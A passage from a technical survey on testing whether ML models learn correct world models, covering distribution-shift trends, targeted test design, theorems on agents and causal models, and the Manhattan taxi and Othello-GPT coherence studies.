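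It is less clear what the selected X-rays have in common. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common among them (68%, against 61% overall), and their mix of patients by sex and race also differed from the overall mix. A hospital could not easily use these differences to predict which of its own patients a model would fail.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives a clearer case, because the shortcut is known. It compares two text classifiers on data where a mention of an actor tended to go with one label. An ordinarily trained classifier got 87.0% right when the cue agreed with the label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. A classifier trained with a method meant to discourage shortcuts got 72.6% and 67.1%, respectively. In a test that pools both kinds of case, the ordinary classifier's gains from the cue offset much of its losses.

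*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the positive trend between held-out accuracy and accuracy under new conditions is an artefact of benchmarks that leave out harmful changes in shortcuts, the non-causal cues a model relies on. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a related theoretical result: the strong positive trend disappears when non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new data. These are good reasons not to infer from the trend that shortcuts are rare, but the trend is still useful because many new conditions leave the shortcuts intact. A test set rebuilt using the original procedure will probably contain most of the original cues, and data from a company's next batch of customers may too.

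### Does the trend hold for foundation models?

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The idea of a line is harder to apply to them, because their training data may include almost anything. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in more than 6,000 language model checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). Instead of accuracy, they measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text.

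The losses followed a smooth curve. If x is a model's loss on general text and y its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, then approximately

y = K(x − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ,

where Eₓ and Eᵧ are the lowest losses achievable with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Model size and training settings barely changed the curve. Even switching between two very different architectures, Llama and Mamba, made little difference. The training data made a large one. For example, two Mamba models of the same size had almost identical losses (3.31 and 3.32) on a common set of educational web text. The one trained on C4, a collection of web pages, had the lower loss on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (2.94 against 3.23). The one trained on The Pile, a more mixed collection, had the lower loss on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (4.51 against 5.04).

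Language models also show a trend, as long as they share their training data. The evidence is limited because most of the models were tiny by today's standards, and the new conditions were ordinary benchmarks that weren't designed to make a learned rule fail. A smooth loss curve also doesn't imply correct answers. One Mamba model followed the curve on a set of difficult science questions but never scored above chance.

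For models that handle both images and text, Salaudeen and colleagues found positive correlations, between 0.62 and 1.00, on the same subsets where the trend had reversed for conventional classifiers. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness. They had not trained these models on either set of images, so both sets may have been new to the models. But many of the data sets are public, so the models may instead have seen both before.

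High accuracy in new conditions can also be misleading. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines foundation models for tables, which predict one column from the others. It shows that, under its assumptions, these models give the same answer for every case that is far enough from the data they were given. Their accuracy on those cases is then the share for which that answer is right. In one data set on incomes, the new cases were all women, fewer of whom had high incomes. Predicting a low income for everyone could therefore match or beat the model's original accuracy, although the prediction no longer depended on anything about the person.

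### What can one infer from a held-out score?

Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far held-out accuracy is likely to be from accuracy on new cases from the same source. For other conditions, a held-out score mainly helps to rank models. If one model beats another by several points, and accuracy before and after a similar change has followed a clear linear trend across similar models, the better one will probably also do better after the change. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing models by held-out accuracy only where such a trend holds. Rebuilt test sets, other photo collections and satellite images from later years are good candidates, but a new hospital is not, judging by results on the Camelyon17 dataset.

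Predicting the actual accuracy takes more information, because each change in conditions has its own line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under the new conditions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a language model that scored 98% on a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence. Its accuracy fell to 83% when the researchers changed the language and to 71% when they rephrased the sentence templates. Nobody could have predicted either figure from the 98% alone. To find a line, evaluators need correct answers for at least some cases from the new conditions and several models' scores on those cases.

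Some methods try to predict performance without labels for the new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods fail when the new data contain a different mix of groups and group membership is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the label. When the researchers removed that correlation by making predictions within one image category at a time, the methods worked reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

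A held-out score is no basis for choosing between models that nearly tie, because changing only the random seed can produce a larger difference than the gap between their scores. It also does not predict how a model will perform when a cue it may be using is reversed, or when something the training data kept almost constant, such as altitude for the kitchen model, varies. Those changes need a targeted evaluation.

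## What does a test need in order to catch a misapplied abstraction?

A targeted evaluation starts with a suspicion about how the model reaches its answers. The kitchen model learned from thermometer readings taken below 150 metres, so an evaluator might suspect that it gives 100 °C as the boiling point of water at any altitude. A good test of that suspicion has seven parts.

| Part | In a test of the kitchen model |
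|---|---|
| A reference model | Published boiling points by altitude |
| A guess about the abstraction the model uses | "Water boils at 100 °C", with no allowance for altitude |
| The conditions under which the abstraction fails | Air pressure well below its sea-level value |
| A way to make valid but unfamiliar cases | Ordinary kitchen questions with the altitude changed to 3,000 metres |
| A check that the model can handle the format | The same questions at 100 metres, and a few that only ask it to repeat the altitude |
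| A score that separates a wrong world model from a slip | How closely the wrong answers match what the suspected rule would give |
| A statement of how much the error matters | Which foods would stay undercooked, and how many users cook at that height |

### Why each part is there

Without a reference model, an evaluator can see that two answers differ but not which is wrong (for domains that have none, see "What can such tests not show?"). The reference's own error must also be smaller than the error the test is meant to catch. For example, one approximation is that water's boiling point falls by 1 °C for every 300 metres of altitude. At 3,048 metres this gives 89.8 °C, while Colorado State University Extension gives 89.4 °C. The approximation is off by 0.4 degrees, so it can expose a 10-degree error but not a quarter-degree one.

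The guess about what the model has learned must be specific enough to predict its answers. "The model always answers 100 °C" predicts an answer of 100 °C at 3,000 metres, and any other answer would count against it, whereas "The model doesn't understand altitude" is too vague to predict a particular answer. Evaluators should write the guess down before they see the results, because almost any set of mistakes can be explained afterwards. Asking why the rule works in the training data helps to find the conditions where it fails. Here it works because air pressure hardly varies between the kitchens, so the test should vary air pressure.

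Questions about unfamiliar cases must still have right answers. Water has no boiling point at 50,000 metres, for example, because the air is too thin for liquid water to exist. One way to keep cases valid is to alter a simulated environment, whose rules then determine the right answer. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this with 43 small grid worlds. An agent first explores a world without rewards and can reset it any number of times. The evaluators then modify that world and add an explicit goal. The agent may have to fill in hidden parts of a scene, detect when the rules change, or plan how to reach a target arrangement. "How can an evaluator search for failures?" covers other ways to find cases.

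A model can also fail a test because it can't handle the form of the question. The usual safeguard is to include cases in the same format where the suspected rule gives the right answer. HANS has such cases, and BERT got nearly all of them right. But a model that answered "yes, it follows" to everything would also do well on those cases and badly on the rest, so they aren't enough on their own. BERT's high score on MNLI makes that explanation unlikely, since a model that always gave the same answer would get only about a third of MNLI right.

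Warrier and colleagues tell the agent the task type, available actions and scoring rules beforehand, so the format should not be unexpected. They also gave the tasks to 517 people, who did much better than five leading AI models of the time, which shows that the tasks are solvable. But people used a graphical browser interface and the models used a text interface, so human success doesn't prove that the text version is easy to handle. Other controls, including models with deliberately planted faults, are covered in "How do we know that the test itself is right?"

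A useful score compares each answer with the suspected rule's prediction as well as with the truth, because accuracy alone doesn't separate a wrong world model from a slip, such as a misread number. Suppose two models each get 12 of 20 questions right about the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres. The first model's eight wrong answers are all 100 °C, and the second's are scattered between 80 and 99. The first model is evidently using the sea-level boiling point some of the time, while the second is making some other kind of mistake. If slips were independent and equally likely to land on any of 20 whole-degree values, including 100, all eight would land on 100 about once in 26 billion tests.

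A low score on a targeted test also doesn't measure how often users will meet the error, because the evaluator has filled the test with cases where it should occur. That frequency depends on how many questions come from high altitudes. The error also varies in seriousness, from a slightly weak cup of tea, which is harmless, to undercooked beans, which can make people ill.

### Choosing cases by disagreement

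Suppose the model's answers scatter around whatever rule it uses, with a standard deviation σ of 1 °C. The evaluator wants to know whether the rule is "always 100" or "1 °C lower for every 300 metres". The average of n independent readings (answers to separate questions) has a standard error of σ/√n. If the two rules differ by Δ degrees at some altitude, and the evaluator wants that difference to be at least three standard errors, then

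n ≥ (3σ/Δ)².

At 150 metres the rules differ by half a degree, so the evaluator needs 36 readings. At 3,000 metres they differ by 10 degrees and the number of readings needed falls to 0.09, so one is more than enough.

That single reading is also far more conclusive. If the evaluator sets the threshold halfway between the two predictions and the scatter is normally distributed, the 36 readings at 150 metres lead to the wrong verdict about 6.7% of the time. The one reading at 3,000 metres does so about once in 3.5 million tests. Averaging also can't remove a constant bias. If faulty thermometers made all the model's answers half a degree too low, then at 150 metres a model that ignored altitude would look exactly like an unbiased one that allowed for it. At 3,000 metres, the same bias would hardly affect the verdict.

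A model's answers may scatter more under unfamiliar conditions, which would make each one less informative. But the rival hypotheses disagree 20 times as much at 3,000 metres as at 150, so the scatter would have to reach 20 degrees before the high-altitude question lost its advantage. In general, the best test cases are those where the hypotheses disagree most relative to the scatter. A held-out test instead samples cases by how often they occur, and any rule that has survived training gives the right answer in most of those.

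Statisticians have long designed experiments this way. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes a simple procedure for two rival models. The experimenter fits both to the data so far, takes the next measurement where the squared difference between their predictions is largest, and repeats. With more than two rivals, the experimenter uses the two that currently fit best. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) discusses a more formal criterion called T-optimality. It can be used, for example, when one model is a special case of the other, as "always 100" is of "100 minus some amount per metre". In that case, a T-optimal design maximises the power of a standard statistical test to detect small departures from the simpler rule.

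Rival models with adjustable parameters are harder to tell apart, because adjusting the parameters can make their predictions similar. A model that ignores altitude need not predict a boiling point of exactly 100 °C. If it were trained on kitchens spread evenly between sea level and 150 metres, its best single prediction would be 99.75 °C, only a quarter of a degree from the right answer at 150 metres. Telling it from the correct model there would take 144 readings instead of 36, though one would still be enough at 3,000 metres. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) addresses this by comparing rivals at the parameter values that make them most alike, so that the design works even in the worst case.

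The best test cases can be surprising. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) used an algorithm to design experiments in which people choose between options with different chances of reward. The algorithm picked extreme probabilities, contrary to the researchers' initial intuitions. Extreme probabilities remove most of the randomness in the rewards, which exposes subtler differences between theories of how people choose, such as whether people tend to stick with the same option. In simulations, these designs identified the correct theory considerably more often than the baseline designs. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applies the idea to neural networks, choosing stimuli for which the candidate networks make clearly different predictions about how dissimilar people will find two faces.

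These methods usually assume that one of the rival rules is right, and a case that separates two rules may not separate either from a third. A model that uses altitude and a model that uses air pressure both predict that water boils at 90 °C at 3,000 metres. Their predictions differ for a pressure cooker, so that is the case to try next.

### Testing how an agent adapts to changes

One question may be enough to choose between two rules, but determining a whole world model takes many more. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind describe sets of tests that would suffice. Both concern agents, systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. If an agent does well on every test in the set, an evaluator can reconstruct the facts about its environment from its choices. So if the reconstruction is wrong by more than the theorem allows, the agent must do badly on at least one test.

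*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers changes to an agent's environment. It describes the environment with a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each value of a variable given its direct causes. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model determines what happens after an intervention, meaning a change to a variable made from outside the system. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and the environment.

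Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems that meet two conditions, the best decisions under every intervention in a broad set determine the entire causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The conditions are that the decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect the payoff, and that no single way of deciding is best whatever the probabilities. The interventions include fixing any variable, changing its values by a rule, and random mixtures of such changes. The evaluator knows the list of variables and how to calculate the payoff, and tells the agent which intervention has taken place. The exceptions to the theorem are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes only the spread of the payoffs and not their average.

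For example, suppose an agent must either serve a pot of beans after a fixed cooking time or wait. Serving earns 1 point if the beans are done and loses 1 if they aren't, and waiting earns nothing. In a mountain kitchen, the beans are done with probability p = 0.2. Serving is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so the agent waits.

To find p from the agent's choices, the evaluator mixes two cases. With probability q, the kitchen is in the mountains, and otherwise an intervention guarantees that the beans are done. The agent knows q but not which case applies. Serving is now worth −0.6q + (1 − q) = 1 − 1.6q, so the agent serves when q is below 0.625 and waits when it is above. The evaluator varies q, finds the switching point and calculates p = 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.2. Repeating this with a sea-level kitchen gives a second probability, and if the two differ, altitude affects cooking. The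 full proof works backwards from the payoff in this way, one variable at a time.

If the agent's average payoff is within δ of the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When δ is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for near-optimal decisions.

*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, an online commentary, objects that real agents have to notice changes with their own senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about them. One of the paper's authors replied that coping without being told is strictly harder. An agent that can do it could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to it too. That reply seems right. The commentary also objects that the reconstructed model need not exist as a component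 inside the agent. This is true, but it doesn't matter to an evaluator who wants to know what the agent's behaviour implies.

The theorem's requirements are a bigger limitation. Few agents will do well under every mixture of interventions, and the requirement that decisions not affect the environment excludes most robots and games. Richens and Everitt expected they could drop this second requirement, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

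### Testing how an agent pursues goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that do change their environment. The goals vary within a single environment, which has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can see which state it is in. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out a single game of chess because captured pieces never return.

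A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, on every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Let P be the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the evaluator's reconstruction of it. Then

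|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose an agent controls a gripper that picks up a box with probability 0.2. The evaluator asks the agent to try 25 times and to commit, with its first action, either to at most r successes or to more than r. At r = 4, the chance of at most r successes is 42%, so a good agent commits to "more". At r = 5, the chance is 62%, so it commits to "at most". The switch at 5 out of 25 gives the probability, 0.2. A less reliable agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

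With one opening move and two sub-goals for each try, this goal has a depth of 51. For a perfect agent and P = 0.5, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 at that depth, and lowering that bound to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. The test can miss rare events entirely, because if P is 0.001, a perfect agent makes the same choices on these 25-try goals as it would if the event never happened.

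The test needs goals that take more than one step to reach. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach in a single step, its choices provide no information about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent can succeed by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely.

The requirement to do well on every goal may be stronger than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, yet the average error of the reconstruction was low and shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agent could handle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version that requires good performance only on average and allows agents to act partly at random.

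Nayebi also shows how the form of a question limits what an evaluator can learn from the answer. An agent that bets on whether an event will happen should bet "yes" whether the chance is 60% or 90%, so the evaluator can't tell from that bet which it is. The evaluator can learn more by asking whether the agent would rather bet on the event or on a lottery with a known chance of winning, and by varying that chance. Ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning are enough to find the event's probability to within 0.05 if the agent always chooses correctly.

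*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that can't see the true state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and nothing penalises slowness, so after its opening choice the agent can act at random until it has made enough tries. Only the opening choice requires knowledge. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal without that knowledge.

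An agent can also be skilled at every goal in a fixed environment without having learned some of its causal relationships. Richens and colleagues point out that when two variables change together, such as air pressure and a barometer reading, the transition probabilities are usually compatible with either one influencing the other. An agent could therefore pass every goal-based test and still make mistakes when the barometer breaks. To catch that error, an evaluator has to change the environment as well as the goal.

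Testing every transition is rarely practical, either. The 20-state world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and testing each at 25 values of r would take 50,000 goals. For cumulative Connect-4 on a six-row board, with a new game starting whenever the board fills up, the same count gives about 4.7 trillion probabilities. Evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of these, so they need a good guess about where the model is wrong. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

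## Does the model know when two situations are the same?

Two taxis that reach the same corner by different streets can make the same turns. If a model's output treats a turn as legal for one taxi but not for the other, it is wrong about at least one of them. A model can also make the opposite mistake by treating two different corners as one. Evaluators can test for both mistakes in any domain whose states and rules they know. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea and used them in the taxi experiment mentioned earlier.

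### States as groups of histories

The reference model in these tests is a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols (such as turns or moves), a starting state, and a table that gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and symbol, which makes the automaton deterministic. An illegal move leads to a reject state that the automaton never leaves.

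Histories can be sorted into groups, with two in the same group if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, shows that a finite automaton can describe the legal sequences if and only if the number of groups is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group. Any two of its states therefore differ in which continuations are legal, so an evaluator can tell them apart by their legal continuations alone.

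For example, a taxi starts at intersection 1 on a street with four intersections, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and can move east (E) or west (W). Both moves are legal at 2 and at 3, so one move isn't enough to distinguish them. Two moves are enough, because EE is legal from 2 but runs off the end of the street from 3. Vafa and colleagues define the boundary between two states as the set of sequences that are legal from the first state but become illegal from the second only at the last move. Among sequences of at most two moves, only EE is on the boundary between 2 and 3.

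Suppose a model has learned only one rule, that taxis never make more than three moves in a row in the same direction. This is true of every possible ride on this street. The histories EE and EEWE both end at 3, and after each of them the model correctly allows E and W, so a test of single moves would find nothing wrong. But the model rejects the continuation EE after the history EE, where it would make four moves east in a row, and accepts it after EEWE, where it would make only three.

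### Compression and distinction

To score these mistakes, take two histories. Let D be the set of continuations that are really legal after the first but not after the second, and let B be the boundary, which is part of D. Let D̂ and B̂ be the same two sets according to the model. Then

boundary recall = |B ∩ D̂| / |B|

boundary precision = |B̂ ∩ D| / |B̂|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the model respects. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

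The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. These histories have no real differences to recall, so the test reports only precision, which is 0 if the model distinguishes between them and 1 if it does not. For the histories EEWE and EE, the model's boundary is {EE} and D is empty, so compression precision is 0/1 = 0.

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. EEW leaves the taxi at 2 and EEWE leaves it at 3, so the real boundary is {EE}. The model allows EE after both histories, so its recall is 0/1 = 0. The histories E and EE also lead to 2 and 3, but the model allows EE only after E, so recall and precision are both 1. The model distinguishes the two intersections as long as the taxi has never turned back, so an evaluator who tested only such rides would miss the error.

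Nobody can list every continuation that a real network allows, so Vafa and colleagues use a sample. For each compression pair, they draw 30 continuations from the model after one history. The pair passes only if the model also gives every turn in all 30 a probability above 1% after the other history. This test is very strict. If the continuations averaged 50 turns, a pair would involve 1,500 turns, and a model that made an isolated mistake once in 2,200 turns would fail about half its pairs. A compression score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong half the time.

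### The streets of Manhattan

The Manhattan experiment used a street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Vafa and colleagues wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

The researchers prepared three training sets. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second had 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, calculated after lengthening every street by a random amount to imitate traffic, and the third had 91 million random walks. For each set, they trained GPT-2-type networks and kept the one with the best held-out performance. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

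| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

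The random-walk network's predictions reflect nearly every real difference between places, but it fails half of the compression pairs. It passed all of them when the researchers looked only one turn ahead. The first two columns of scores alone would suggest that all three networks had learned the map.

They also drew the map that each network's routes imply. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm invents the street that lets the route continue for longest. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these was much closer to Manhattan's, so random errors added to a correct map can't explain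 the network's routes.

An incorrect map might not matter if the directions are always good. To test this, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's turns with random legal turns, as a road closure might, and let the network continue from there. The destination could always still be reached. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
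|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The shortest training routes averaged about 38 turns, so if the test routes were similar, about 32% of them would include at least one detour at the 1% rate. The share of valid routes fell by 30 points, which suggests that nearly every detour made the route invalid. The random-walk network handled detours far better, though its score at 75% fell to 0.51 when the researchers always forced the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

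### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the random-walk network's activations and reached a different diagnosis. For each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting patterns identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested.

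The network also uses this information. When the researchers edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position next to its goal, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials for 94% of intersections. The network encoded streets as well. After the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and fed in a turn, the pattern for the correct neighbour grew more than any other for 76.6% of the streets.

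According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns because it misidentifies the taxi's intersection. Thousands of intersection patterns share a small part of the activations and interfere with one another. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This tends to happen on rides that have already taken at least 60 turns and still have at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the rides used to draw the map.

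They also explain the failed compression tests this way. In all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed, the network represented the correct intersection at the end of both histories. Moving the destination farther away, with the histories unchanged, cut the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures therefore came from the long rides that followed the histories. Artificially strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the score on the standard test from 0.524 to 0.691.

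A navigation system that has the right map but loses its place still sends people down streets that don't exist, and by the behavioural definition its world model is wrong on those rides. The distinction matters for fixing this network, which seems to need practice on long rides more than new facts about streets. It also weakens the argument from the corrupted map, because that comparison ruled out random errors, and the errors of a network that has lost its place depend on its estimate of its position.

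The defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the network trained on exact shortest routes, and 17.1% did in the one trained on noisy routes. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the training data matters most.

Changing what the network learns to predict may also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression scores from training networks to predict several turns at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains networks to also predict their own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small networks trained on random walks, next-latent prediction raised the compression score only from 0.523 to 0.556.

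### What do probes of Othello-GPT prove?

The best-known evidence that a network can learn the state of its world comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

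In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the synthetic version's 0.01%. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

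Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board and found an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can produce.

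Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for colour cannot reverse its answer depending on whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change how the network represented a disc. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report accuracy of up to 99% across seven kinds of language model.

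A high probe score can be weak evidence if the answer is easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier could guess the board from who placed each disc and when, without working out any colour changes. The classifier got 80% of squares right, while a linear probe with the labels black, white and empty had got only 74%, so the old linear result was no evidence that the model tracked the board. With "mine" and "yours" in place of black and white, the classifier gets 81% and the probe 99%, and Garg calculates that the probe closes 92% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Together with the edits, this is strong evidence that the synthetic version tracks the board and uses it.

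But a readable board doesn't guarantee coherent play. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on both versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship version scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When they replaced 10% of each version's moves with random legal ones, the synthetic version completed 97% of games without an illegal move and the championship version completed 5%.

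Both earlier tests ranked the two versions correctly. The championship version made hundreds of times as many illegal predictions as the synthetic version, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong, against 1.7% for the synthetic version. Vafa and colleagues' claim that these tests made the versions look similar is therefore a little unfair. But neither test would have led anyone to expect the championship version to score zero for compression when a probe could read its board with about 90% accuracy.

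Even the synthetic version, despite its near-perfect scores, gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up this probability in *From States to Dynamics* and found that it grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. A move drawn at random from the model's predictions at that point would be illegal about once in 14 tries. Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so the network may be using simpler cues alongside the board.

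### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the network probably works out the board by combining many local rules. One rule, in effect, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when one of the discs in between belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the error. The researchers also found 610 neurons that almost perfectly detect patterns of discs that make a particular move legal.

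*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that short decision trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, this cut a move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The rules evidently matter, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far.

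Finding heuristics in a network doesn't rule out a world model, though some readers think it does. The comments under the original post give two good reasons. A program that checks moves with a neat loop would also look like many small local checks if a computer ran them all at once. And a network with eight layers can't replay up to 60 moves in sequence, so it has to take some kind of shortcut. Its behaviour depends on whether the rules together give the right answer in every position, and for the synthetic version they very nearly do. Knowing the rules still helps an evaluator, because positions where several of them conflict are a sensible place to look for errors.

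An evaluator also can't use a probe to tell which rules the network will apply next. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with variants. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs in a line change colour, so the same moves can lead to different boards in the two games. The networks represented squares similarly for both games. A probe trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probe.

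### Who sits where?

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on a puzzle with three people and three seats. The state is the set of seating plans that the statements so far leave open. For example, "Anna is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave only one plan. "Cara is in seat 3" and "Anna is in seat 1" leave the same one, so a coherent model should treat any further statement the same way after either pair.

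The models could reason in writing before they answered. When the statements determined the whole plan, the models named it correctly between 77% and 100% of the time, with GPT-4 at 100%. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, with GPT-4 at 0.21, and their distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57.

All eight models are now obsolete, and the scores overstate how inconsistent they were. Each compression pair involved up to five further statements, and a model failed the pair if its two verdicts differed on any of them. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently after each history. Its two verdicts on a statement then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and all five pairs of verdicts agree with probability 0.82⁵, or about 37%. The results are still useful because they show that a model can solve every finished puzzle and yet give inconsistent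 answers about unfinished ones.

### Are these tests fair?

The 1% threshold is a concern because the evaluator chooses it and the scores depend on it. For the random-walk network, raising the threshold to 10% lowers compression precision to 0.16. Lowering it to 0.01% raises compression precision to 0.79, with distinction precision of 1.00 and distinction recall of 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression precision reaches 0.99, but distinction recall falls to 0.11 because the network accepts almost anything.

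Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network is incoherent at every threshold. No network has a perfect set of scores, but 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 indicate a much better map than the headline figure of 0.50 does. The network trained on shortest routes does poorly whichever threshold is used, with a distinction recall of at most 0.29 at all four.

The low distinction recall of the shortest-route and championship networks is partly a result of how the test defines a mistake. A network that had learned shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The distinction test would count this as an error about which streets exist, although the low probability only reflects that the turn makes a bad route. Championship players likewise avoid legal moves that are bad, so a network trained on their games would give those moves low probability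 too. In random walks and random games, any legal move can occur, so a low probability is much better evidence that the network treats the move as illegal.

But preferences can't explain the detour results. After a detour, the network generates its own next turn, and a turn onto a nonexistent street is a mistake regardless of its preferences. The objection is also weaker for compression, because a network with fixed preferences should apply the same ones after either history.

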